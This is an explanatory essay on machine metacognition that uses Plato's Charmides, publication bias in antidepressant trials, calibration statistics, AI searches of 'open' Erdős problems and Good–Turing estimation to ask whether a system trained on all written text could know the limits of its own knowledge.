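# Whether a machine that holds all human knowledge could know the limits of its own knowledge

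## What it would mean for a machine to know what it does not know

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and judge one's own knowledge. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, and psychologists measure it by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then checking the answer. Researchers have recently begun to run the same kind of test on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text. What used to be a thought experiment therefore now has practical importance. If a machine had taken in everything that humans have recorded in a form it can read, could it recognise what it still did not know, and how far should anyone believe its confident answers?

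Tom Murphy's short story *The Big Question* (2024) describes such a case. A team builds a machine called Actual Thought and gives it all the digital information it can legally get. The machine designs a skyscraper in 20 minutes. When engineers remark that the structure runs closer to its limits than usual, it replies that they use a factor-of-two safety margin to cover what their models leave out, and that its own model leaves out less but it has still added a smaller margin: "I recognize my own limitations". Later, in front of about 2.6 billion viewers, its makers ask how humans should live to maximise happiness, satisfaction and the longevity of the species. After five minutes it answers that intensive agriculture, high technology, metals and artificial intelligence lead to extinction, and that people do best in medium-sized groups within the wider community of life. Nearly all the viewers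 dismiss this in two seconds: "Nah. That can't be right." The story does not separate the question of whether the machine really knows its limits from the question of whether its listeners could tell if it did. The machine's statement about its limitations does not establish that it knows them, and nobody in the story has yet built the skyscraper. Murphy plainly sides with the machine, but his viewers have seen it succeed only at engineering drawings, which are weak evidence that it knows how people should live.

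### Socrates, the doctor and the quack

Both questions come up in Plato's dialogue *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and an Athenian named Critias try to define temperance (*sophrosyne* in Greek, which also means self-control and soundness of mind). A summary on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, describes the dialogue as the earliest and most radical Greek investigation of self-knowledge.

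Critias proposes that temperance is knowing oneself. Socrates asks what this knowledge is about, because every other "science" (Lamb's word for any body of expert knowledge) has a subject distinct from itself. Medicine deals with health, and reckoning with odd and even numbers. Critias answers that temperance alone is the science of the other sciences and of itself. Socrates adds that it must then be the science of the lack of science too, and Critias agrees. By this definition, only the temperate person will know what he knows and what he does not know, and be able to judge the same in other people.

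Socrates doubts that a science of science is possible. He points out that nobody has a kind of vision that sees itself and other visions but no colour, or a fear that fears only fears. A quantity greater than itself would also have to be smaller than itself. These comparisons do not refute Critias, and Socrates does not claim that they do. He says he distrusts his own ability to settle the question, and he grants for the moment that such a science may exist.

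He then asks what use the science of science would be to someone who had no other knowledge. Such a person could tell that a given thing is knowledge. But people know health by medicine, harmony by music and building by the builder's art, so without these he could know only *that* he knows something, not *what* he knows. The same limit applies to testing other people. To find out whether a man who calls himself a doctor really is one, an examiner has to judge whether what the man says about health and disease is true and whether he treats them correctly, which takes knowledge of medicine. A temperate man who has not learned medicine therefore cannot tell a doctor from a quack.

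This step removes the great benefit that Critias and Socrates had imagined, a household or city run without error because everyone in it does only what he knows and hands the rest to those who know it. Plato leaves a smaller benefit. Someone who has the science of science and has also learned a subject will learn more easily, see things more plainly, and test others more surely on the matters he has learned himself. According to the PhilPapers summary, people are most confident that knowledge of knowledge is possible when they mean only knowing that one knows, but most confident that it is useful when they mean knowing what one knows.

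The argument assumes that temperance is knowledge of knowledge and of nothing else. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness and the Third Offering to the Savior*, a study of the passage, lists this exclusivity as one of four parts of Critias's definition. A machine that has taken in the whole record doesn't fit the definition, because it also holds medicine, or at least the medicine that people have written down, along with music and building. So it gets the smaller benefit, which is large for such a machine because it has learned every recorded subject and could therefore examine the quack.

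Even so, knowing medicine does not give the machine self-knowledge. Socrates' doctor understands health and disease but, as a doctor, knows nothing about knowledge. A machine could likewise hold every published medical fact and have no reliable way to tell which of its medical answers are sound. Its medical knowledge is also limited to what has been written down. To check a claim beyond that, it would need better medicine than anyone has recorded, and without it the machine is in the same position as the temperate man facing the quack.

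Listeners are in that position from the start. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces what he calls the novice/expert problem to this passage. The problem is how a layperson can judge a supposed expert without sharing the expertise. He also gives a reason to think Socrates' conclusion is too strong. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how well the witness sees. By the same reasoning, a patient who knows no medicine can count how many of a doctor's patients recover. Such indirect checks require results that somebody can observe. Anyone can see whether a skyscraper stands, but advice on how the species should live might take centuries to show a result, and people would still disagree about what counted as a good one.

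### Five kinds of ignorance

"What the machine does not know" covers several different things, and more reading helps with some of them much more than with others.

A *missed fact* is something in the record that the machine has not kept or cannot retrieve. A likely example is the birthday of a schoolteacher who appears in print once, in a local newspaper obituary.

A *recorded error* is a false claim that the record presents as true. From the 1920s until 1956, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, but the right number is 46. A machine that had read every biology book available in 1950 would have learned that humans have 48.

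*Unrecorded knowledge* is what a person or group knows but nobody has written down. A ferryman knows where the sandbank in his stretch of river has moved since last winter, but has never had a reason to record it.

An *open question* is one that people have asked and nobody can yet answer, such as what dark matter consists of.

An *unasked question* is one that nobody has yet thought to ask. Nobody can give a current example, because writing it down would turn it into an open question, but past examples are easy to find. In 1850, nobody asked why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, because nobody knew that the universe expands.

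The ideal machine has read everything, kept everything and can find any of it, so by definition it has no missed facts. The other four kinds remain. It still has the wrong chromosome number, and its perfect memory preserves the mistake. It might catch some errors by noticing that two parts of the record conflict, but an error that everyone repeats produces no conflict. The ferryman's sandbank is absent from the record. For dark matter, the record contains the question and a good deal of evidence, but no answer. A machine that reasoned well might work out the answers to some open questions, but it would need that reasoning in addition to what it had read. The record doesn't contain the unasked question at all, which makes it hard to say in logical terms what it would mean to be aware of it.

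These kinds also differ in how easily the machine could notice them. If the ideal machine searches the whole record for the position of the sandbank and finds nothing, it learns that the position is not recorded, but not whether some ferryman knows it. When it looks up the chromosomes, it finds the same answer in every textbook, so no gap in the record prompts it to doubt that answer.

### How a language model comes to state a confidence

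Current language models are the closest existing approximation to this machine, but they fall well short of it even on missed facts because of how developers train them.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should go to "Paris". The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. The parameters end up encoding some passages word for word, but not most of the text. A fact that appears in thousands of places will usually leave a usable trace, while one that appears only once often won't. In post-training,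 people or other programs rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to make the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions.

This procedure need not produce a measure of how much the model knows, so researchers have had to find ways to estimate its confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several. The simplest is to ask the model, which then writes something like "I'm 70% sure", generating the number as text in the same way as the rest of its answer. Another method reads the token probabilities directly. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability that the model gives to the letter it picks. On an open-ended question, researchers let the model answer, ask it separately whether that answer is true,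 and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". They can also ask the same question many times and check how often the answers agree.

These methods can give different figures for the same answer. According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the percentages models write out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the written percentages are mostly too high, and that post-training with human feedback made the answer probabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, match its accuracy less closely.

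A token probability is primarily a probability about text. A model trained only on the books of 1950 would put a high probability on "48" as the next word after "the number of human chromosomes is". That prediction would be accurate about the text, even though humans have 46 chromosomes.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the claims a calibrated source makes with 80% confidence are true. *Discrimination*, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know".

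A confident machine should be more than calibrated, as weather forecasting shows. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster says "30% chance of rain" every morning. Over 200 days it rains on 60, as his forecasts implied. He is perfectly calibrated, but he cannot tell one day from another. Meteorologists call a forecast that only repeats the long-run average "climatology". JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to judging forecasts, uses it as the example of a forecast with no sharpness, meaning no tendency to predict extreme values.

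A second forecaster in the same town gives a 90% chance of rain on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. She gives a 10% chance on the other 150 days, and it rains on 15. The total is again 60 rainy days, and she too is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

One common measure of the difference is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting a tie as half. The first forecaster scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and the second scores about 0.86. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out when it applies AUC to the confidence of language models.

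Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so that lower is better. The first forecaster gets 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second gets 0.09. As Zhu and Ebert explain in their account of forecast verification, the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

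Uncertainty measures how variable the weather itself is, and it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both forecasters. Calibration error is zero for both. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain among days given the same forecast differs from the overall 30%. It is zero for the man who never changes his forecast and 0.12 for his colleague, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

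For a language model, the forecast is "the answer is right" instead of "it rains". A model that gets 60 of 200 hard questions right and attaches 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which 60 answers are right. If the model answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it declines all 200 questions, including the 60 it would have got right. If the threshold is 20%, it answers all 200 and gets 140 wrong. Under the 50% rule, a model with the second forecaster's pattern answers 50 questions and gets 45 right, and it would have got only 15 of the 150 it declines right. How well a rule for saying "I don't know" works therefore depends on the model's discrimination. Steyvers and Peters report a separate problem in present models, a reluctance to express uncertainty.

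Discrimination in turn depends on knowing the subject. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, take this principle from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling one kind of case from another under noise. A judge's performance on the original task, written d′, determines how much information the judge has for rating its own answers, unless more information arrives after the answer. So a model can look better at self-assessment just because it is better at the task. To separate the two, they compute meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. They tested three models from 2025, including GPT-5, on small two-way tasks such as guessing whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Every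 ratio was above 0.5 and below 1. The results on these narrow tasks are weak evidence about factual knowledge, but the principle behind the ratio is close to Socrates' point that testing a doctor requires knowing medicine.

Good discrimination can also come with terrible calibration. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who attaches 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The right answers always rank higher, but anyone who takes the 99% literally will be badly misled. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. A listener who checked enough answers would learn to read "99%" as "wrong", but relabelling cannot help the man who says 30% every day, because he gives every day the same number.

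But the repair requires checked answers, which seriously restricts its use for a machine that has read everything. Open questions have no checked answers, and the answers to other questions usually come from the same record the machine has read, including its mistakes. An examiner in 1950 would have wrongly accepted 48 as the number of human chromosomes, so a machine that gave that answer with 99% confidence would have improved its calibration score.

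## What the written record leaves out and gets wrong

If a machine had read everything, how well it could know its own limits would depend on what people chose to write down, what they left out, and how honestly they stated their doubts. Some faults in the record leave traces that a careful reader could find, but a machine could read every page and never notice the rest.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

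Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell, and he called the knowledge they cannot put into words *tacit*. In one of his examples, most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers but cannot say how. A description such as "brown eyes and a narrow chin" fits thousands of other people too.

His explanation depends on attention. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face, and relies on the eyes, the chin and the distances between them without attending to them. In a 1962 paper, Polanyi argues that we can describe what we attend to directly, but are uncertain or entirely ignorant of what we rely on while attending to something else. Focusing on the details does not help, because a detail that takes up all our attention loses the meaning it had as part of the face. The ferryman from the previous section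 could draw a map of his sandbank if anyone asked, but a person who wrote down everything she could say about her friend's face would still leave out most of what she uses to recognise it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asks how a society can make good use of facts that people could easily state but that no single mind possesses. Scientific knowledge, in the sense of general rules, is only part of what people know. Almost everyone also knows something about "the particular circumstances of time and place" that others do not. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route) that would otherwise sail half-empty. He might know that a certain ship leaves port on Thursday with room in its hold, a fact that is worthless by Friday.

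Hayek concluded that a central planner could not collect this knowledge as statistics, because adding up the cargo space of a merchant fleet, for example, means ignoring where each ship is and when it sails. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* discusses a passage in which he says planners must leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot". This man knows too little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply the information he lacks. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. A machine that had read every price list would likewise learn that tin had become scarce, but the prices alone would not show why.

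Local facts have become much easier to record since 1945, when Hayek made his argument about economic planning. Ships now broadcast their positions by radio. A sonar survey could find the sandbank, or an interviewer could ask the ferryman. Even tacit knowledge can enter the record without anyone putting it into words. Face-recognition programs, for example, learn to recognise faces from photographs labelled with names.

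This reply is good for skills that have visible results and for facts that somebody expects to be useful, but it is weaker elsewhere. People install sensors to measure things they already care about, and an interviewer gets answers only to the questions she thinks to ask. The shipper has a reason to keep quiet, since he profits only while his competitors don't know about the empty hold. Local facts also go out of date, so a record that was complete last night may lack what has changed since.

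The machine could still learn from the record that such gaps exist, because the record includes Polanyi's and Hayek's essays and many instructions to ask a local. The machine could be sure that people know things it doesn't, even though it couldn't list them. Estimating how much is missing is a separate statistical problem.

### Trials that never reached the journals

Gaps in the record are more misleading when they all favor the same conclusion. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing and 1,000 teams test it. About 50 of them will get a positive result by luck. If only those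 teams publish, a reader will find about 50 studies, all reporting that the drug works.

Rosenthal later helped to measure the size of the problem for antidepressants. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) examined 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. A company seeking approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application with the FDA, fix its methods of analysis in advance and hand over the raw data. The agency's files therefore included trials that had failed. The team found 74 trials of these drugs in all, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each one, writing to the manufacturer if they found nothing.

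| The FDA's judgement of the trial | Article reported a positive result | Article reported a result that was not positive | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Someone who read only the journals would find 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The unpublished trials account for only part of the difference. Eleven of the published trials had not succeeded on the outcome their designers chose beforehand, and the articles presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of those articles left out the original outcome altogether.

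The journals also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured strength as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among patients). On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data on all 74 trials. For the published trials alone, the average in the FDA's data was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the gap came from missing trials, and 0.04 from how the articles described the trials they covered.

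Our reader would have correctly concluded that the drugs work better than placebo, because each of the 12 still did when the team pooled that drug's FDA results. But she would have overestimated their effect by about a third. If she had used the journals to predict whether another trial of this kind would succeed, she would have put the chance at 94%, when it was actually about half. Reading the same articles more carefully would probably not have helped, since Turner and colleagues say that none of the statistical tests for selective reporting can reliably detect it or rule it out.

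A register helps by giving the reader a second list to compare with the journals. If 74 trials are on the register and 51 of them are in the journals, she knows that 23 are missing, even without knowing their results. To detect the 11 misleading articles, though, she needs a register that also states which outcome the researchers chose in advance.

The ideal machine would have read the FDA's files as well as the journals, and could make this comparison for every drug. How much it would find depends on what people have registered and made readable. For the eight older antidepressants, the team worked from paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Paddock reported in 2008 that, according to Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins, researchers were leaving many studies off the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. If nobody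 registers or publishes a trial, the machine would have no list on which to find it. Most human activities, such as inventing recipes, have no register of attempts, so nobody has a list of the failures.

The antidepressant figures come from one class of drugs and from trials that companies ran to get approval, so other fields may do better or worse. The team also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some published trials as unpublished. It could not tell whether the companies, the authors or the journal editors were responsible for trials going unpublished.

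### Error bars that were too narrow

Even published results can be stated with too much confidence. Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, a range around the measured value that shows how far off they think it might be. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a range of about 2.3 standard deviations on each side should contain the true value 98% of the time. A much better later measurement should then fall outside the old range in about 2 cases out of 100.

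Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98% range 7% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside the range ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

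Measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern one, a well-known case of what physicists and philosophers of science call a bandwagon effect. A likely mechanism is that experimenters keep looking for mistakes when their result seems odd, but stop when it matches everyone else's. A reader who treated each measurement as independent evidence would have been far too sure of the wrong number.

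Another cause is a fault that affects every reading in the same way. In a 2002 reprint of their paper, Henrion and Fischhoff mention Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron in 1912 by watching drops of oil. He used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and 15 years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations. Repeating the experiment with the same value would not have exposed the error. According to Physics Today's *Systematic errors in physical constants*, two laboratories that measured the same constant almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors, which had "no more to do with the real errors than the neatness of the laboratory".

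Suppose a language model has learned to reproduce physicists' values along with their error bars. If it assigns 98% confidence to each of those 306 ranges, there should be about six misses, but there will be about 21. The extra misses come from the physicists' overconfidence, which the model has copied without adding any error of its own.

A machine could do better by reasoning about the record as Henrion and Fischhoff did. Both the old estimates and the newer ones are in print, so it could count how often the old ranges missed the newer values and widen today's ranges to match. It would be hard to decide how much to widen them, because a miss rate of 7% calls for a small correction and one of 57% for a large one, and nobody yet has the better measurements that would show which rate applies to today's values. In fields where researchers seldom repeat a measurement with better instruments,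 the machine would have few newer estimates to compare.

### Conclusions that nobody had drawn

The record can also imply things that no person knows. In the 1980s Don Swanson, who worked on information retrieval at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical articles. Twenty-five articles described how dietary fish oil changes the blood, and 34 others described how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease, in which fingers turn white and numb because cold narrows their blood vessels. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Together, their articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed before Swanson published the argument in 1986.

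Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested the idea on 32 patients, who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, the 1989 report, gives the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group as 31 minutes at the start and 47 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another underlying disease. Of these patients, 5 of 11 on fish oil had no attack under the test conditions at one of the later visits, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early account of the trial as support for his method. The trial does provide some support, but it was very small.

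Before 1986, nobody had asked whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's, although published articles already contained the information needed to raise the question. A machine that could connect any article with any other might find many more such questions, but it would also have to discard many false leads. A million articles make about 500 billion pairs, and two true findings can still lead to a false conclusion, for example if the change in the blood is too slight to affect the fingers. Swanson found only a hypothesis in the library, and testing it required experiments with patients and cold water. He was also combining existing ideas, which is easier than conceiving a new theory.

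### "Open" problems with answers in print

Whatever follows from proved theorems is true, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. This makes mathematics a good place to look for answers that the record contains but people have overlooked.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered his unsolved problems across more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that labels each one "open" or "solved". Two years later Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, gave that company's model GPT-5 every "open" problem and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the label. They report in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the model found published solutions to 10 of the problems and notable partial progress on 10 more.

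People had missed these solutions for ordinary reasons. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and one of them contained the answer. Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

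Sawhney and Sellke say that calling a problem "open" meant, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. Bloom has said it meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. The label was easy to mistake for a claim that nobody had solved the problem. Unlike the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes, a wrong "open" label is an error that a perfect reader of the record could catch, because the record also contains the proof that contradicts it.

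Google DeepMind tried the problems on a larger scale in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 "open" problems to Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and human mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 correctly answered a misread or misstated version of the problem, and 13 correctly answered what Erdős had meant to ask. Of those 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, but the team had once counted nine, and it calls its classification at best an upper bound on novelty. The mathematicians spent the most time finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem.

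Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. That is fair for the 13, but we can infer little from it about the other 687. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the system found, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

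For three of the eight old solutions, Aletheia produced its own proof before people found an earlier one in print. Problem 397, for instance, was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team read the agent's reasoning logs and saw no sign of copying, but could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solution in pretraining. These cases are especially relevant to self-knowledge because people cannot tell from a correct proof whether the system worked it out or half-remembered it.

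People using these systems have made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977.

Systems can also err in the other direction and declare an open question closed. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, had a language model judge whether papers settled any of about 2,000 listed problems in AI and database research. It returned 41 verdicts that a paper had solved or refuted a problem. The researchers checked these by hand and rated 9 correct, 30 partly correct and 2 wrong. Only one of the seven "solved" verdicts involved a paper that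 settled the problem's central question. The model's most common mistake was to treat current methods' failure at a task as proof that the task is impossible. The model was given only titles and abstracts, and the researchers did not read the full papers either, so this was a test of quick judgements. Still, a machine that updates its own list of open questions could make similar mistakes.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs settled many of the problems. The 2025 searches are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can prove, but they remain good evidence that a problem may be labelled "open" on little evidence. In response, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began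 to post failed searches on the website as well, noting when GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in print.

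## What a learner can work out about the gaps in its data

A record of a failed search covers only one mathematical problem, so a machine could not measure everything it lacks this way without already having a list of what is missing. It can use the items it already has to estimate how much is missing. The machine would find it harder to determine whether its uncertainty about a question comes from gaps in its knowledge or from chance in the world, and whether a statement absent from its data is false or just new.

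### Counting what turns up once

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the basic method of estimation at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as part of their work on Germany's Enigma ciphers.

Suppose a birdwatcher writes down the species of every bird she sees. After 1,000 sightings, 20 species appear on her list exactly once. To estimate the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species, she can cross out one entry at random and pretend that it is the next bird. It would have been new to her if its species appears nowhere else on the list, which is true of 20 entries out of 1,000. So the chance is about 2%. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

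chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of items seen

The algebra gives the same answer. If a species makes up a share p of the birds, the chance of missing it in N sightings and then seeing it next is p(1 − p)^N. Adding this up over all species gives the chance that the next bird is new. The chance of seeing the species exactly once in N sightings is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so the expected number of species seen once, divided by N, is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1). The two sums differ only in the exponent, which hardly matters when N is large. The birdwatcher can therefore estimate the chance that the next bird is new by dividing the number of species seen once by N, without knowing how many species there are or how common each one is.

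The best-known example is Efron and Thisted's *Estimating the number of unseen species* (1976), which estimates how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different ones, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. He used 14,376 of them only once. Dividing 14,376 by 884,647 gives 1.6%, so about one word in 60 on the first pages of a newly found Shakespeare play should be a word that appears nowhere in his known works. The 1.6% is a share of all the words on the page, including repeats, whereas the words he used only once make up 46% of the different words in his known works.

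If the chance stayed at 1.6% through a second body of work as long as the first, it would contain 14,376 new words. But the chance falls as new words become familiar ones, and Efron and Thisted correct for this. Suppose that Shakespeare uses a certain word λ times on average in a body of work this long. The chance that it is absent from the first body is e^−λ, and the chance that it appears in the second is 1 − e^−λ, which equals λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 and so on. The chance of his using it exactly x times is e^−λ × λ^x/x!. Multiplying out and adding up over all words therefore gives a simple rule for the number of new words:

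words used once − words used twice + words used three times − …

For Shakespeare this comes to 11,430, with a standard deviation of 178.

The total number of words Shakespeare knew is much harder to estimate. Efron and Thisted estimate that he knew at least about 35,000 more than he used, and they explain why the data can't set a maximum. Suppose he also knew a million words so rare that he would use each of them, on average, once in a million bodies of work this size. Only about one of them would appear in the works we have, so the word counts would be almost the same with or without them. A formula devised by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which Efron and Thisted call "a model we know must ultimately fail", matches the counts of rare words remarkably well but implies that Shakespeare's vocabulary was infinite.

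Language Log's *Why estimating vocabulary size by counting words is (nearly) impossible* makes the same distinction about Turing's method in general. The method works reasonably well for estimating how much probability to reserve for unseen kinds, but much less well for estimating how many such kinds there are. A machine that had read a billion statements could therefore estimate the chance that the next one would be new to it, but would have little idea how many statements it had not seen.

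### When the next item comes from somewhere else

The estimate depends on future items coming from the same source as past ones. Efron and Thisted say they would not expect their results to hold if the newly discovered writing by Shakespeare consisted entirely of business letters.

Someone who counted the facts that appear only once in the written record could estimate how often the next page would contain a new one. But the position of the ferryman's sandbank will never be written down, so the count would be the same whether there were one such ferryman or a million. The count would not reveal the antidepressant trials missing from the journals either, because it applies only to what the next published article would contain.

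The source can also change over time. In 2019, a machine could have accurately estimated how often new medical articles would use terms it had never seen. By the spring of 2020, that estimate would have been much too low, because articles about COVID-19 used many new terms.

The statistics magazine Significance describes a method called capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many items are on none of them. Suppose two historians independently list the plays performed in a town. One finds 60 and the other 50, with 30 plays on both lists. The second historian found half of the first one's plays, so her 50 are probably about half of all the plays, which makes the total about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 plays are on neither.

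This works only if being on one list doesn't make a play more likely to be on the other. If both historians used the same surviving playbills, their lists would overlap heavily, and they would wrongly conclude that they had found nearly everything. This is a serious problem for a machine that compares parts of the record, because newspapers, encyclopedias and textbooks tend to cover the same famous people and leave out the same obscure ones. Their overlap would make the record look more complete than it is.

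### A minimum error rate for language models

The same count gives a minimum error rate for *base models*, which are language models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies facts that follow no pattern, which it calls arbitrary facts. Its main example is birthdays. Knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help anyone guess a schoolteacher's.

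They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. A birthday that appears in one obituary and nowhere else counts as a singleton. Einstein's birthday does not, because it appears many times. By the Good–Turing argument, the singleton rate is roughly the chance that the next question will be about somebody whose birthday the model has never seen. With at least 99% probability, their theorem gives

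error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, ignoring leap years. N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for luck in which examples the model got. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and there are 100 million examples. The second term, 2/364, is about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.0146. Since 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 is about 0.18, the base model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate at most slightly above 20%, so this minimum could not be much higher. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.9, making the minimum negative and therefore uninformative.

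Suppose a model remembers every birthday it has read, but in 20% of cases it has to answer about somebody it has never read about. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. Pretraining trains it to imitate real text, which includes these people's birthdays, so it states birthdays for them as often as real text does, and 364 out of 365 are wrong. These errors come from birthdays the model never read, not from ones it forgot. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many never appear.

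The model gives some answers a probability above 1/E. The term δ is the difference between how often such answers appear among the model's own answers and how often they appear among real answers from the source of the training data. For the model that spreads its guesses evenly, both percentages are 80%, so δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would make that improvement. δ measures the calibration of the probabilities a model gives to text, not of the confidence it states in its claims.

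| What the model does when asked about a person it has never read about | δ | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates | 0 | 18% | about 20% |
| Answers "I don't know" | about 20% | none | 0% |
| Always answers "1 January" | about 20% | none | about 20% |

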